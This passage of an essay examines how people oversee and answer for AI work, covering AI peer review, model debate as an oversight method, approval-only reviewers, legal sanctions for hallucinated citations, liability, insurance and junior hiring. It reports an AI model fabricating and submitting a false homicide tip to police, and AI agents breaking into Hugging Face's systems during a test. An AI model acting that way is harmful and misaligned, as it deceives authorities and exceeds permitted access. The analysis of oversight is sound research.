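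Those top scores are far higher than the journal reviewers' scores, though the papers and errors were different. Litvak did not count false alarms, which someone has to separate from the real errors. The machines were also better at finding some kinds of error than others. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports that AI reviewers caught problems that people had overlooked, such as data loaded in reverse order, but fell short on interpretation.

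A machine's critique can narrow a reviewer's attention. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) finds that a detailed AI critique covers a lot of ground but influences which issues people look at. A reviewer who works through the machine's list may be less likely to look for what it leaves out. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, a 2024 model that criticised other models' answers, outperformed people working alone, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

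### Debate between models

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Each model is meant to expose the other's errors so that the judge does not have to find them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

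Judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. In an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debate and dropped slightly with a single adviser.

The improvement in the 2026 study is probably real, but the final score was unimpressive compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The starting score was low because Carro and colleagues recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The percentages imply that there were 92 judges, so the final score has a margin of error of about ten points. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the score to 65.3 per cent. Letting judges discuss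 the question after the debate did not improve the score.

The single adviser is also a weak standard of comparison, because researchers tell it which answer to defend and half the time that answer is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that an adviser free to choose its answer would be a fairer test. The usual set-up does show how a persuasive adviser can mislead judges when it is wrong. In experiments described in *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

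Debate has worked best when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see. Carro and colleagues note that without that advantage, it has not consistently beaten asking the judge directly. Jain and colleagues found no gain from a one-round debate about their 280 sentences. Weaker AI models are not a dependable substitute for human judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

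### When people can only approve

How useful a person's review is depends on whether they can check the work alone, can check it with help, or can only approve it. A doctor who treated the patient can see without help that a note describes a splint nobody applied. In such cases, the reviewer is limited by time or attention. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented, though any reviewer could have looked them up.

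How much people need to check depends on how often a system is wrong and how well it shows them where to look. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's tasks and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

Bainbridge described monitoring a computer as an "impossible task" when the computer is used because human judgement is not good enough. The person monitoring it has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept, and can only judge whether they look reasonable. Lack of time can have the same effect on people who do have the skill. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners given fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

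*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reading the output, and should supervise them while the agents are working. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that this kind of supervision can make a computer less efficient, because it has to use methods and a speed that let a person follow its decisions in detail.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers add information by mixing known faults into the work and comparing how often they reject faulty and sound items. Suppose a reviewer rejects 40 per cent of faulty items and 5 per cent of sound ones. The reviewer is eight times as likely to reject a faulty item as a sound one, so the review adds information. If giving the reviewer a critique or a set of quotations raises the 40 per cent to 70 without raising the 5, that material is helping. A reviewer who rejects 5 per cent of both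 adds no information, whatever legal weight their signature carries. Because a more capable model makes fewer obvious mistakes, a reviewer who passes this test with one model may fail it with the next.

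## Law and incident records: who answers for machine work

There are three ways to answer for a machine's work: a person can check each output, a person can sign for it, or a firm can pay if it fails. People often merge these arrangements when they argue that humans will stay involved however capable machines become, because somebody has to answer for the result and a machine has no money or professional licence to lose.

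| Arrangement | Human time per day |
|---|---|
| Someone checks each report for three minutes | 50 hours |
| Someone signs each report in ten seconds | Under 3 hours |
| The firm pays for any report that causes harm | None |

Somebody is accountable in every row, but only the first keeps people close to the work.

### Signing without checking

Courts have the fullest record of people answering for machine errors. Language models sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers and people representing themselves have cited them. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the legal researcher Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He had identified 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

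The number of cases per quarter seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes this mainly to better models and tools. But decisions reach the database late, so the recent figures will probably rise. For example, the present counts imply about 1,400 cases by the end of March, but KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reported just over 1,200 in early April.

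Lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of their filings, however they produce them, but many have signed them without checking. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. When the judge demanded an explanation, he filed two more documents, each with another false citation. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59. She said she objected only to the refusal to verify the results, not to the use of AI for legal research and writing.

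The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

Having more people sign off on legal documents doesn't necessarily prevent errors. The Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog showed why lawyers should* (2026) describes a Californian dispute over custody of a dog in which one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm then cited the same cases in a draft order, which a judge signed. Eugene Volokh, a law professor quoted in the article, thinks thousands of fabrications may have escaped notice.

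Penalties can be severe. A federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the European Court of Human Rights barred a lawyer from representing applicants for two years. The court said that a "cursory check" of its own database could have exposed many of her errors, and that its staff spent considerable time verifying her submission.

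Judges usually look for the individual who could have checked the AI's work. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm with its own rules on AI and over 200 trained staff. The court made him pay $2,500 himself and did not penalise the firm. Keckley's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (2026) reports a Delaware case in which the judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility.

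As models improve, lawyers may find it harder to keep doing the reading these duties require. New models almost never invent academic references, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. Invented cases may become just as rare. Checking 60 citations at ten minutes each takes ten hours, and a lawyer who never finds an error will be tempted to stop. But a brief can cite a real case and still describe it wrongly. When the lawyer in Brinsa's example learned that his quotations were false, he deleted the quotation marks and left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

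Software can confirm that a case exists, so a duty to verify doesn't always require a person to do the checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to court rules that requires verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could meet much of that duty with a reliable citation checker, but would still answer for any mistake it made.

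### Rules that require a person

The European Union's AI Act imposes one of the broadest legal duties of human oversight. The duty covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, migration and the courts. *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can monitor them, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The people overseeing a system must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

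Article 14 does not generally require a person to review each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before an organisation acts on it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, but it sets no minimum share of cases that a person must review.

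These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that are safety components of products such as medical devices. So there is no record yet of how regulators treat an overseer who approves everything.

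An older EU rule gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore cannot rely on an employee's formal approval to show that a person made the decision.

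Publishers have tried similar rules. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* requires the forum's established users to vouch for everything in an AI-assisted post. Its suggested minimum is one minute of work per 50 words, or 40 minutes for a 2,000-word post. The policy is unusual in specifying how much attention people should give to text they vouch for.

*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* changed the forum's rules in 2026. Text that a model wrote or substantially edited now has to go in a labelled block, even if a person revised it afterwards. The reasoning is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes, and an author may not hold a belief that a model put into words. Moderators said in the comments that they did not trust authors to judge whether they really stood behind such text. The forum uses software to detect unlabelled AI writing.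 An earlier rule still applies to AI agents, which normally need a human collaborator who puts in substantial effort and vouches for the result.

Scientific authors have always been responsible for their references, but this responsibility achieves little when nobody enforces it. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers that found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers. Only about one paper in 900 had an invented reference, so most authors either checked their references or had no invented ones to catch.

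### What workers choose to verify

Even when no law requires it, people also check work if they expect to face the consequences. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Twelve of the workers were owners or founders, and 21 dealt with clients. They rarely found drafting the hard part and put their effort into making a draft defensible before a client saw it, which Abdulhamid and colleagues call "release work".

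People often checked AI output because they might have to defend a claim. A sales and marketing lead found an answer plausible but still had to look for sources, because the tool's links did not work. A partner in a legal business had a librarian compare legislation with the official gazette and told staff to go back to the statutes. Others sent factual questions to a search engine, or gave the same prompt to three AI tools and compared the answers.

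Some people would not hand certain work to AI at all. One research and development lead let AI analyse figures but insisted that financial decisions "still remain with me". A sales lead used AI for emails but would not give it the company's monthly sales figures. A trainer in the power industry warned against using AI outside one's own expertise, because "you cannot review it, you cannot check".

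These interviews are better evidence for the accountability argument than a signature on a form, since the workers said they checked because they had a reputation to lose. But the interviews took place between July and October 2023, when one participant's version of ChatGPT had no information from after September 2021. Tools with current information and working links would remove some of the reasons for checking. The accounts are also self-reported, and nobody measured how many errors the workers caught. Owners who deal directly with clients have more to lose than an employee approving an agent's work for a large company.

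### The moral crumple zone

Assigning a person to a machine can also be a way to make that person take the blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator has limited control but absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

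One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the plant's designers had given them misleading information.

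The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a less clear-cut case. An Uber test car hit her while driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. US accident investigators found that the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but never identified her as a pedestrian. They also found that the operator had been looking at a phone, and they criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

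The operator could have watched the road, so the blame had some basis. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a mostly reliable machine for hours, and people are bad at that kind of task.

Most of the lawyers who cited invented cases had time, access to the sources and the power not to file, so they were not in a moral crumple zone. An employee who must approve 500 decisions a shift, cannot see the evidence and needs a manager's permission to reject anything lacks all three. If the law punishes that employee, the employer gets someone to blame but the public gets no real check. The Delaware judge allowed for this problem by sparing the lawyer who got the filing late.

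### Systems that act without a reviewer

Regulators have sometimes let a system decide alone and made a company responsible for the result. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. In the trial behind the decision, it detected 87.2 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of the others (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018).

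At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the system refers 87 of the 100 to a specialist, along with 84 healthy patients. It clears the other 829, including 13 who have the disease, without a specialist seeing their images. The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, says it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. American Medical Association policy says developers of autonomous diagnostic systems should do both. Doctors are still responsible for choosing suitable patients and following up the results.

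Utah announced a pilot in January 2026 in which Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, leaving out painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system can act alone. Even if they found no errors in 250, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2 per cent (3 ÷ 250), so this check would miss rare dangers. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance that covers the AI's decisions.

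Driverless taxis make far more decisions than anyone could approve. Waymo's remote staff can respond when a car sends a query about an unusual situation, but they don't authorise each manoeuvre. California requires companies that put self-driving cars on its roads to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. Rules for traffic violations came later. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and had no driver to ticket. A California law in effect since July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the company.

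| | Who checks each decision | Who pays for the system's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal screening | A specialist, but only for patients it refers | The maker and its insurer |
| Prescription renewals | Doctors for the first 250 in each class | Doctronic and its insurer |
| Driverless taxis | Nobody | Mainly the taxi company and its insurer |

These cases show that accountability does not always require a person to judge each output. But each system does only one kind of work, its errors are fairly easy to define, and a known company is responsible for it. A general-purpose agent that both writes contracts and contacts suppliers is much harder to license in this way.

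### Where responsibility fell in two incidents

Companies can also be liable for systems that no regulator has approved. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the model invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. In the tip, the model claimed to recall seeing someone near the scene who matched a description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in,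 enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

The AI model's false homicide tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic ended the automated test and added a validation step to future tests, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reports.

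Responsibility fell on the company, and no employee was publicly blamed. But the company could answer for the tip without anyone having read it before Claude sent it. The added validation may or may not involve a person. The case also shows a weakness of holding firms responsible afterwards, because the police did not know they had anything to complain about until Anthropic found the tip in its own records.

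The second, more serious incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A nonprofit had already filed a separate suit, which OpenAI called "completely without merit".

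California's case concerns how OpenAI built and contained its agents, rather than whether an employee approved a particular command. If the state won, OpenAI and its competitors would have a stronger reason to invest in safeguards. These could include more human supervision, but also better isolation, automated monitoring or less capable agents. No court had decided the claim as of early December 2026.

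### Can liability and insurance replace individual review?

Supporters of liability argue that it lets firms find the cheapest way to prevent harm. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues for strict liability, under which a developer can owe damages even if it took reasonable care. The EU is moving in this direction for some harms, with new product-liability rules that treat software as a product and apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

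Even under strict liability, a firm may find it cheaper to pay for its system's errors than to employ human reviewers. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a year, is wrong once in 1,000 and causes $2,000 of damage each time. The firm owes $200,000 a year. If checking each decision costs $5 and catches half of the errors, the firm spends $500,000 to save $100,000. It will do better to drop the checks and compensate the victims, and society may be better off too if the payments fully make up for the harm.

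Liability often fails to compensate victims. Money can't restore a life, and the New York lawyer's payment to the other side did nothing for the client who lost the case. Victims may never discover the error, or the firm may be unable to pay. For harms too large to compensate, Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe. Naito would keep a human reviewer at the end of the chain, which makes most sense where an error is irreversible and the reviewer has a good chance of catching it.

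Insurance can ensure that money is available, and insurers can set prices from a system's overall record instead of inspecting each decision. Driverless taxis have the best evidence. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, examined liability claims over 25.3 million miles:

| | Waymo | Expected for human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims | 9 | 78 |
| Bodily injury claims | 2 | 26 |

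An insurer with figures like these has no reason to ask for a person in the driver's seat. The bodily injury result is based on very few claims, but the property figures alone show a large difference.

Insurance cover for general-purpose AI has more gaps. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A firm may therefore wrongly believe that its ordinary liability policy covers an AI agent's mistakes.

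Specialist insurance policies exist, but they can leave customers to bear the losses from ordinary errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that pays when a system performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 per cent to 85 per cent, the insurer may pay for the resulting losses, but errors within the original 5 per cent would not trigger a payout.

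Insurers particularly fear many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects ten claims a year and should see more than 20 less than once in 500 years. If all the firms use the same model and the losses can only come from a fault that hits every firm at once, there is a 1 per cent chance each year of 1,000 claims, or $1 billion. The average annual loss is $10 million either way, but an insurer that could easily survive the first case might go bankrupt in the second.

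Human review would help with that problem only if reviewers at different firms noticed the fault before it spread. An insurer could make review a condition of cover, as it can require a factory to have sprinklers. It would have most reason to require review for general-purpose agents, which have no long claims record, and less reason once it had enough data to price their errors without it.

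## Jobs, pay and what workers expect

If people are moving from producing work to judging it, employers should compete for those who judge well, and experienced staff should see more jobs and higher pay. If autonomous systems are taking over the work, demand for senior staff should eventually fall too. Junior jobs could shrink in either case, so a fall in junior hiring doesn't show which is happening. Rising senior pay wouldn't quickly show this either, because in the O-ring model people can become more valuable until shortly before machines take over their last tasks.

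### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They split occupations into fifths by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could affect.

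Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 employed at the start). The shortfall was 15 per cent in data to July 2025.

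Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10 per cent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them.

Senior staff have therefore kept their jobs, but the pay rise that the judgement view predicts is hard to find. Base pay moved similarly in exposed and unexposed jobs. Starting pay for older recruits rose slightly faster in exposed jobs, while pay for people who stayed with one employer rose more slowly. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highly paid jobs where a premium for judgement would probably appear first.

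Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's usage labels to separate occupations where people mostly delegate to Claude from those where they mostly collaborate with it. Employment of the youngest workers fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation of extra delegation. Greater collaboration was not associated with a similar fall, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers in their forties. These results are consistent with the idea that how people use AI matters as well as how much they use it, though the labels are imprecise.

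### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet blame rising interest rates for the fall in job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI. They point out that these advertisements peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. Advertisements for junior and senior posts then fell roughly in parallel.

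They also show how a general hiring freeze can appear to affect only young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of people at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because people moving up from younger groups replace those who leave.

Ageing probably explains part of the pattern, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, where fewer workers start at 22 or later. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates barely changes the estimate, although the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods.

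Over-hiring during the pandemic explains more. Relative to the least exposed jobs, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, and the other 17 took employment below its 2018–2019 level. Adjusting for education also halves the estimated gap since 2022, from 18 points to 9. The smaller figure is better if graduates did badly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling. But if AI hurts graduates because it has learned what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

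Remote work is a third possible explanation, because beginners are harder to supervise and teach at a distance. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they analysed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, a difference of two standard deviations between occupations in either one predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both in the same analysis, the remote-work effect remained and the AI effect was often indistinguishable from zero. The timing also supports their case, because the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

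But the jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can affect (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77), so small differences in data can determine which one better predicts hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar test on the payroll records, AI exposure still predicted fewer young recruits. Peter Cappelli, a management professor, told Fortune (2026) that the remote-work study had "only very indirect measures of remote work" and even weaker ones of AI use. He also thinks employers use AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

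National data show a much smaller gap than the payroll records do. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the ADP sample, but by only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, a difference that could be due to chance. ADP's sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had not started looking. That doesn't contradict the payroll study, because a graduate who can't find programming work and becomes a teacher lowers employment in exposed jobs without adding to unemployment.

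### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't better isolates AI's effect, if the two groups would otherwise have hired alike. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, identified about 10,000 American firms that had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work. Junior employment at those firms fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms within six quarters of the start of 2023, while senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. Tasks that AI could do also became less common in the firms' advertisements for junior posts.

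The fall began when the tools were still poor. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon, in which case some of the jobs could return if firms had expected too much. Such a return now looks less likely because models have improved so much since then.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) has the strongest design. It studies the coding assistant GitHub Copilot at 5,414 large firms that already stored their code with GitHub. These firms review their GitHub contracts on schedules fixed before Copilot existed, and buying Copilot is easier during a review. Some firms therefore adopted it earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

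A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical staff. The review had changed only about one firm in five's decision about Copilot, so the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that they hired 29 per cent fewer technical staff, or 39 a quarter instead of 55. The reviews made no difference to hiring before Copilot's launch, or to the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff afterwards.

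| | Estimated effect of adopting Copilot |
|---|---|
| Junior software engineers hired | About 40% fewer |
| Experienced software engineers hired | No clear change |
| Experience of those experienced recruits | About 1.3 years more |
| Share of them with a master's or doctorate | 4.7 percentage points higher |
| Staff leaving or dismissed | No clear change |

Firms became choosier about experienced engineers but did not hire more of them. This partly supports the judgement view, since employers want better judges but, so far, not more of them. Raymond and Dillon also attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to wider economic conditions, so both AI and the economy may have contributed.

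Copilot at that time was a collaborative tool that suggested code and answered questions while a programmer worked, but it still reduced demand for beginners. Firms can therefore employ fewer people even as people and machines work more closely together. The data end in June 2025, before most firms used agents that complete whole tasks. Dillon also works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

### Jobs that mostly produce and jobs that mostly judge

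These studies classify jobs by seniority or by what AI can do. Gan tested the division of labour directly by having a language model score 19,265 descriptions of work tasks on whether the person produces something or judges it. If AI were pushing people into judgement, white-collar jobs that are mostly production should have started to fall behind after 2022.

Occupations with more production work grew more slowly, by about one percentage point a year for each standard deviation of extra production work. But they had been growing more slowly since at least 2012, and Gan found no break after 2022, though the analysis could have detected only a large one. Most of the difference is between broad groups of occupations, such as office support compared with health, education and management. Within those groups, the difference is a fifth as large and may be due to chance. An ageing population that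 needs more nurses could produce the same pattern without AI.

Between 2019 and 2025, average wages grew faster in production-heavy jobs, the opposite of what the judgement view predicts. The lowest-paid people may have left those jobs first, which would raise the average without anyone's pay increasing. A separate test found no harm to young workers, but it covered only people already in work or looking for it and could not measure hiring.

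### Radiologists and Klarna

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because machines would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Deena Mousa (2025) reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, 48 per cent more than in 2015. Prices rose by about a third over the same period, so their pay rose by only about a tenth in real terms.

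Radiologists spend much of their time on work other than reading images, such as talking to patients and colleagues, and hospitals order more scans as scanning gets quicker and cheaper. Most of the approved software also looked for only one or a few conditions. The case shows that a machine can do well on a profession's best-known task without shrinking the profession. It is weaker evidence of what would happen with a system that could read any scan and write the report.

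In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month, the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

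Klarna made only a small retreat from automation, though many writers tell the story as a retreat. By November 2025 it estimated that its assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Its total staff had fallen from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907, mainly because it didn't replace people who left. Average pay costs per employee had risen from $126,000 to $203,000, though some of that increase may be because lower-paid staff left. These figures are consistent with both views, since the judgement view predicts higher pay for the staff who remain and the autonomy view predicts fewer jobs.

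### Where the next evaluators come from

People usually learn to judge work by doing it. A junior lawyer who has drafted fifty contracts knows where contracts go wrong. If AI drafts them instead, the firm saves money now but may later have nobody who can check the drafts. Gan calls this the evaluator pipeline, and his model shows that a shortage of evaluators would appear slowly.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 senior members, 3.3 per cent of them leave each year, and it takes ten years to become senior. If firms permanently halve junior hiring, the number of seniors stays at 1,000 for the first ten years. It then falls towards 500, with the gap halving about every 21 years, so about 750 seniors remain three decades after the cut.

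Nobody can yet test this prediction, and AI may become good at evaluation before the shortage arrives. Human judgement could suffer sooner, because juniors who let a model write their drafts lose practice from the first day. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) argues that generative AI is already making it harder for junior software engineers to become senior.

A single firm has little reason to solve the problem, because a competitor can hire away a beginner who turns out to be good once the firm has trained them. Lambert and Schindler cite a field experiment by the economist Amanda Pallais, who found that hiring inexperienced workers reveals how able they are, but that the workers benefit from this in the wider market and the firm that hired them does not. Firms therefore hire fewer beginners than would be good for the economy, even without AI.

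AI may change where beginners start rather than shut them out. Before Copilot, 72 per cent of junior technical recruits started in coding-heavy jobs, and Raymond and Dillon's estimates imply that adoption cuts this to 52 per cent. A larger share of the juniors still hired start in areas such as systems and infrastructure, where they might learn a different kind of judgement. If remote work is the main cause of the fall in junior hiring, the remedy is simpler, because managers can bring beginners into the office.

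The main reply to the pipeline argument is that AI can teach. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies. New agents gained most, and those with two months' experience did as well as unaided agents with more than six. Agents kept some of the improvement when the software was down, which suggests that they had learned from it. *Beyond Automation* (2025) cites research by Samuel Muehlemann finding that firms adopting AI offer more apprenticeships.

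This is good evidence that AI can speed up training in jobs with short, repeated tasks. It doesn't show that people trained this way learn to spot a machine's mistakes, which evaluators need to do. Faster training also helps only the people firms hire, and Hosseini and Lichtinger note that firms that adopted AI have stopped recruiting beginners, the group that gains most from AI in experiments.

### What Claude users expect

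In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users about their work, and it linked about 9,700 users' answers to records of their Claude use. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years' experience gave a lower estimate of the share of their tasks AI can do now than people in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points. They most often mentioned judgement and knowledge of the situation when asked what AI would never be able to do.

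The people who delegated most were more likely than others to expect AI to improve their pay, job security and chances of finding work, and to make their work more meaningful. This may be because enthusiasts delegate more, although the result held when Anthropic allowed for how long people had used Claude. Early delegators may be wrong to expect the same benefits for everyone else, even if they are right about their own, because skill with agents gives someone an advantage only while colleagues lack it.

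Heavy delegators reported learning as much as other users. Overall, 68 per cent said they learned more with AI, but a person can feel they are learning more while losing a skill.

One in ten respondents thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 per cent. So far, though, firms have mostly kept the juniors they had and hired fewer new ones.

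When Anthropic asked what people hoped the economy would look like in ten years, over half described working with AI on things that mattered to them, and just over half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. Many people expressed both hopes. These answers reflect what users want, which may differ from what their employers will pay for.

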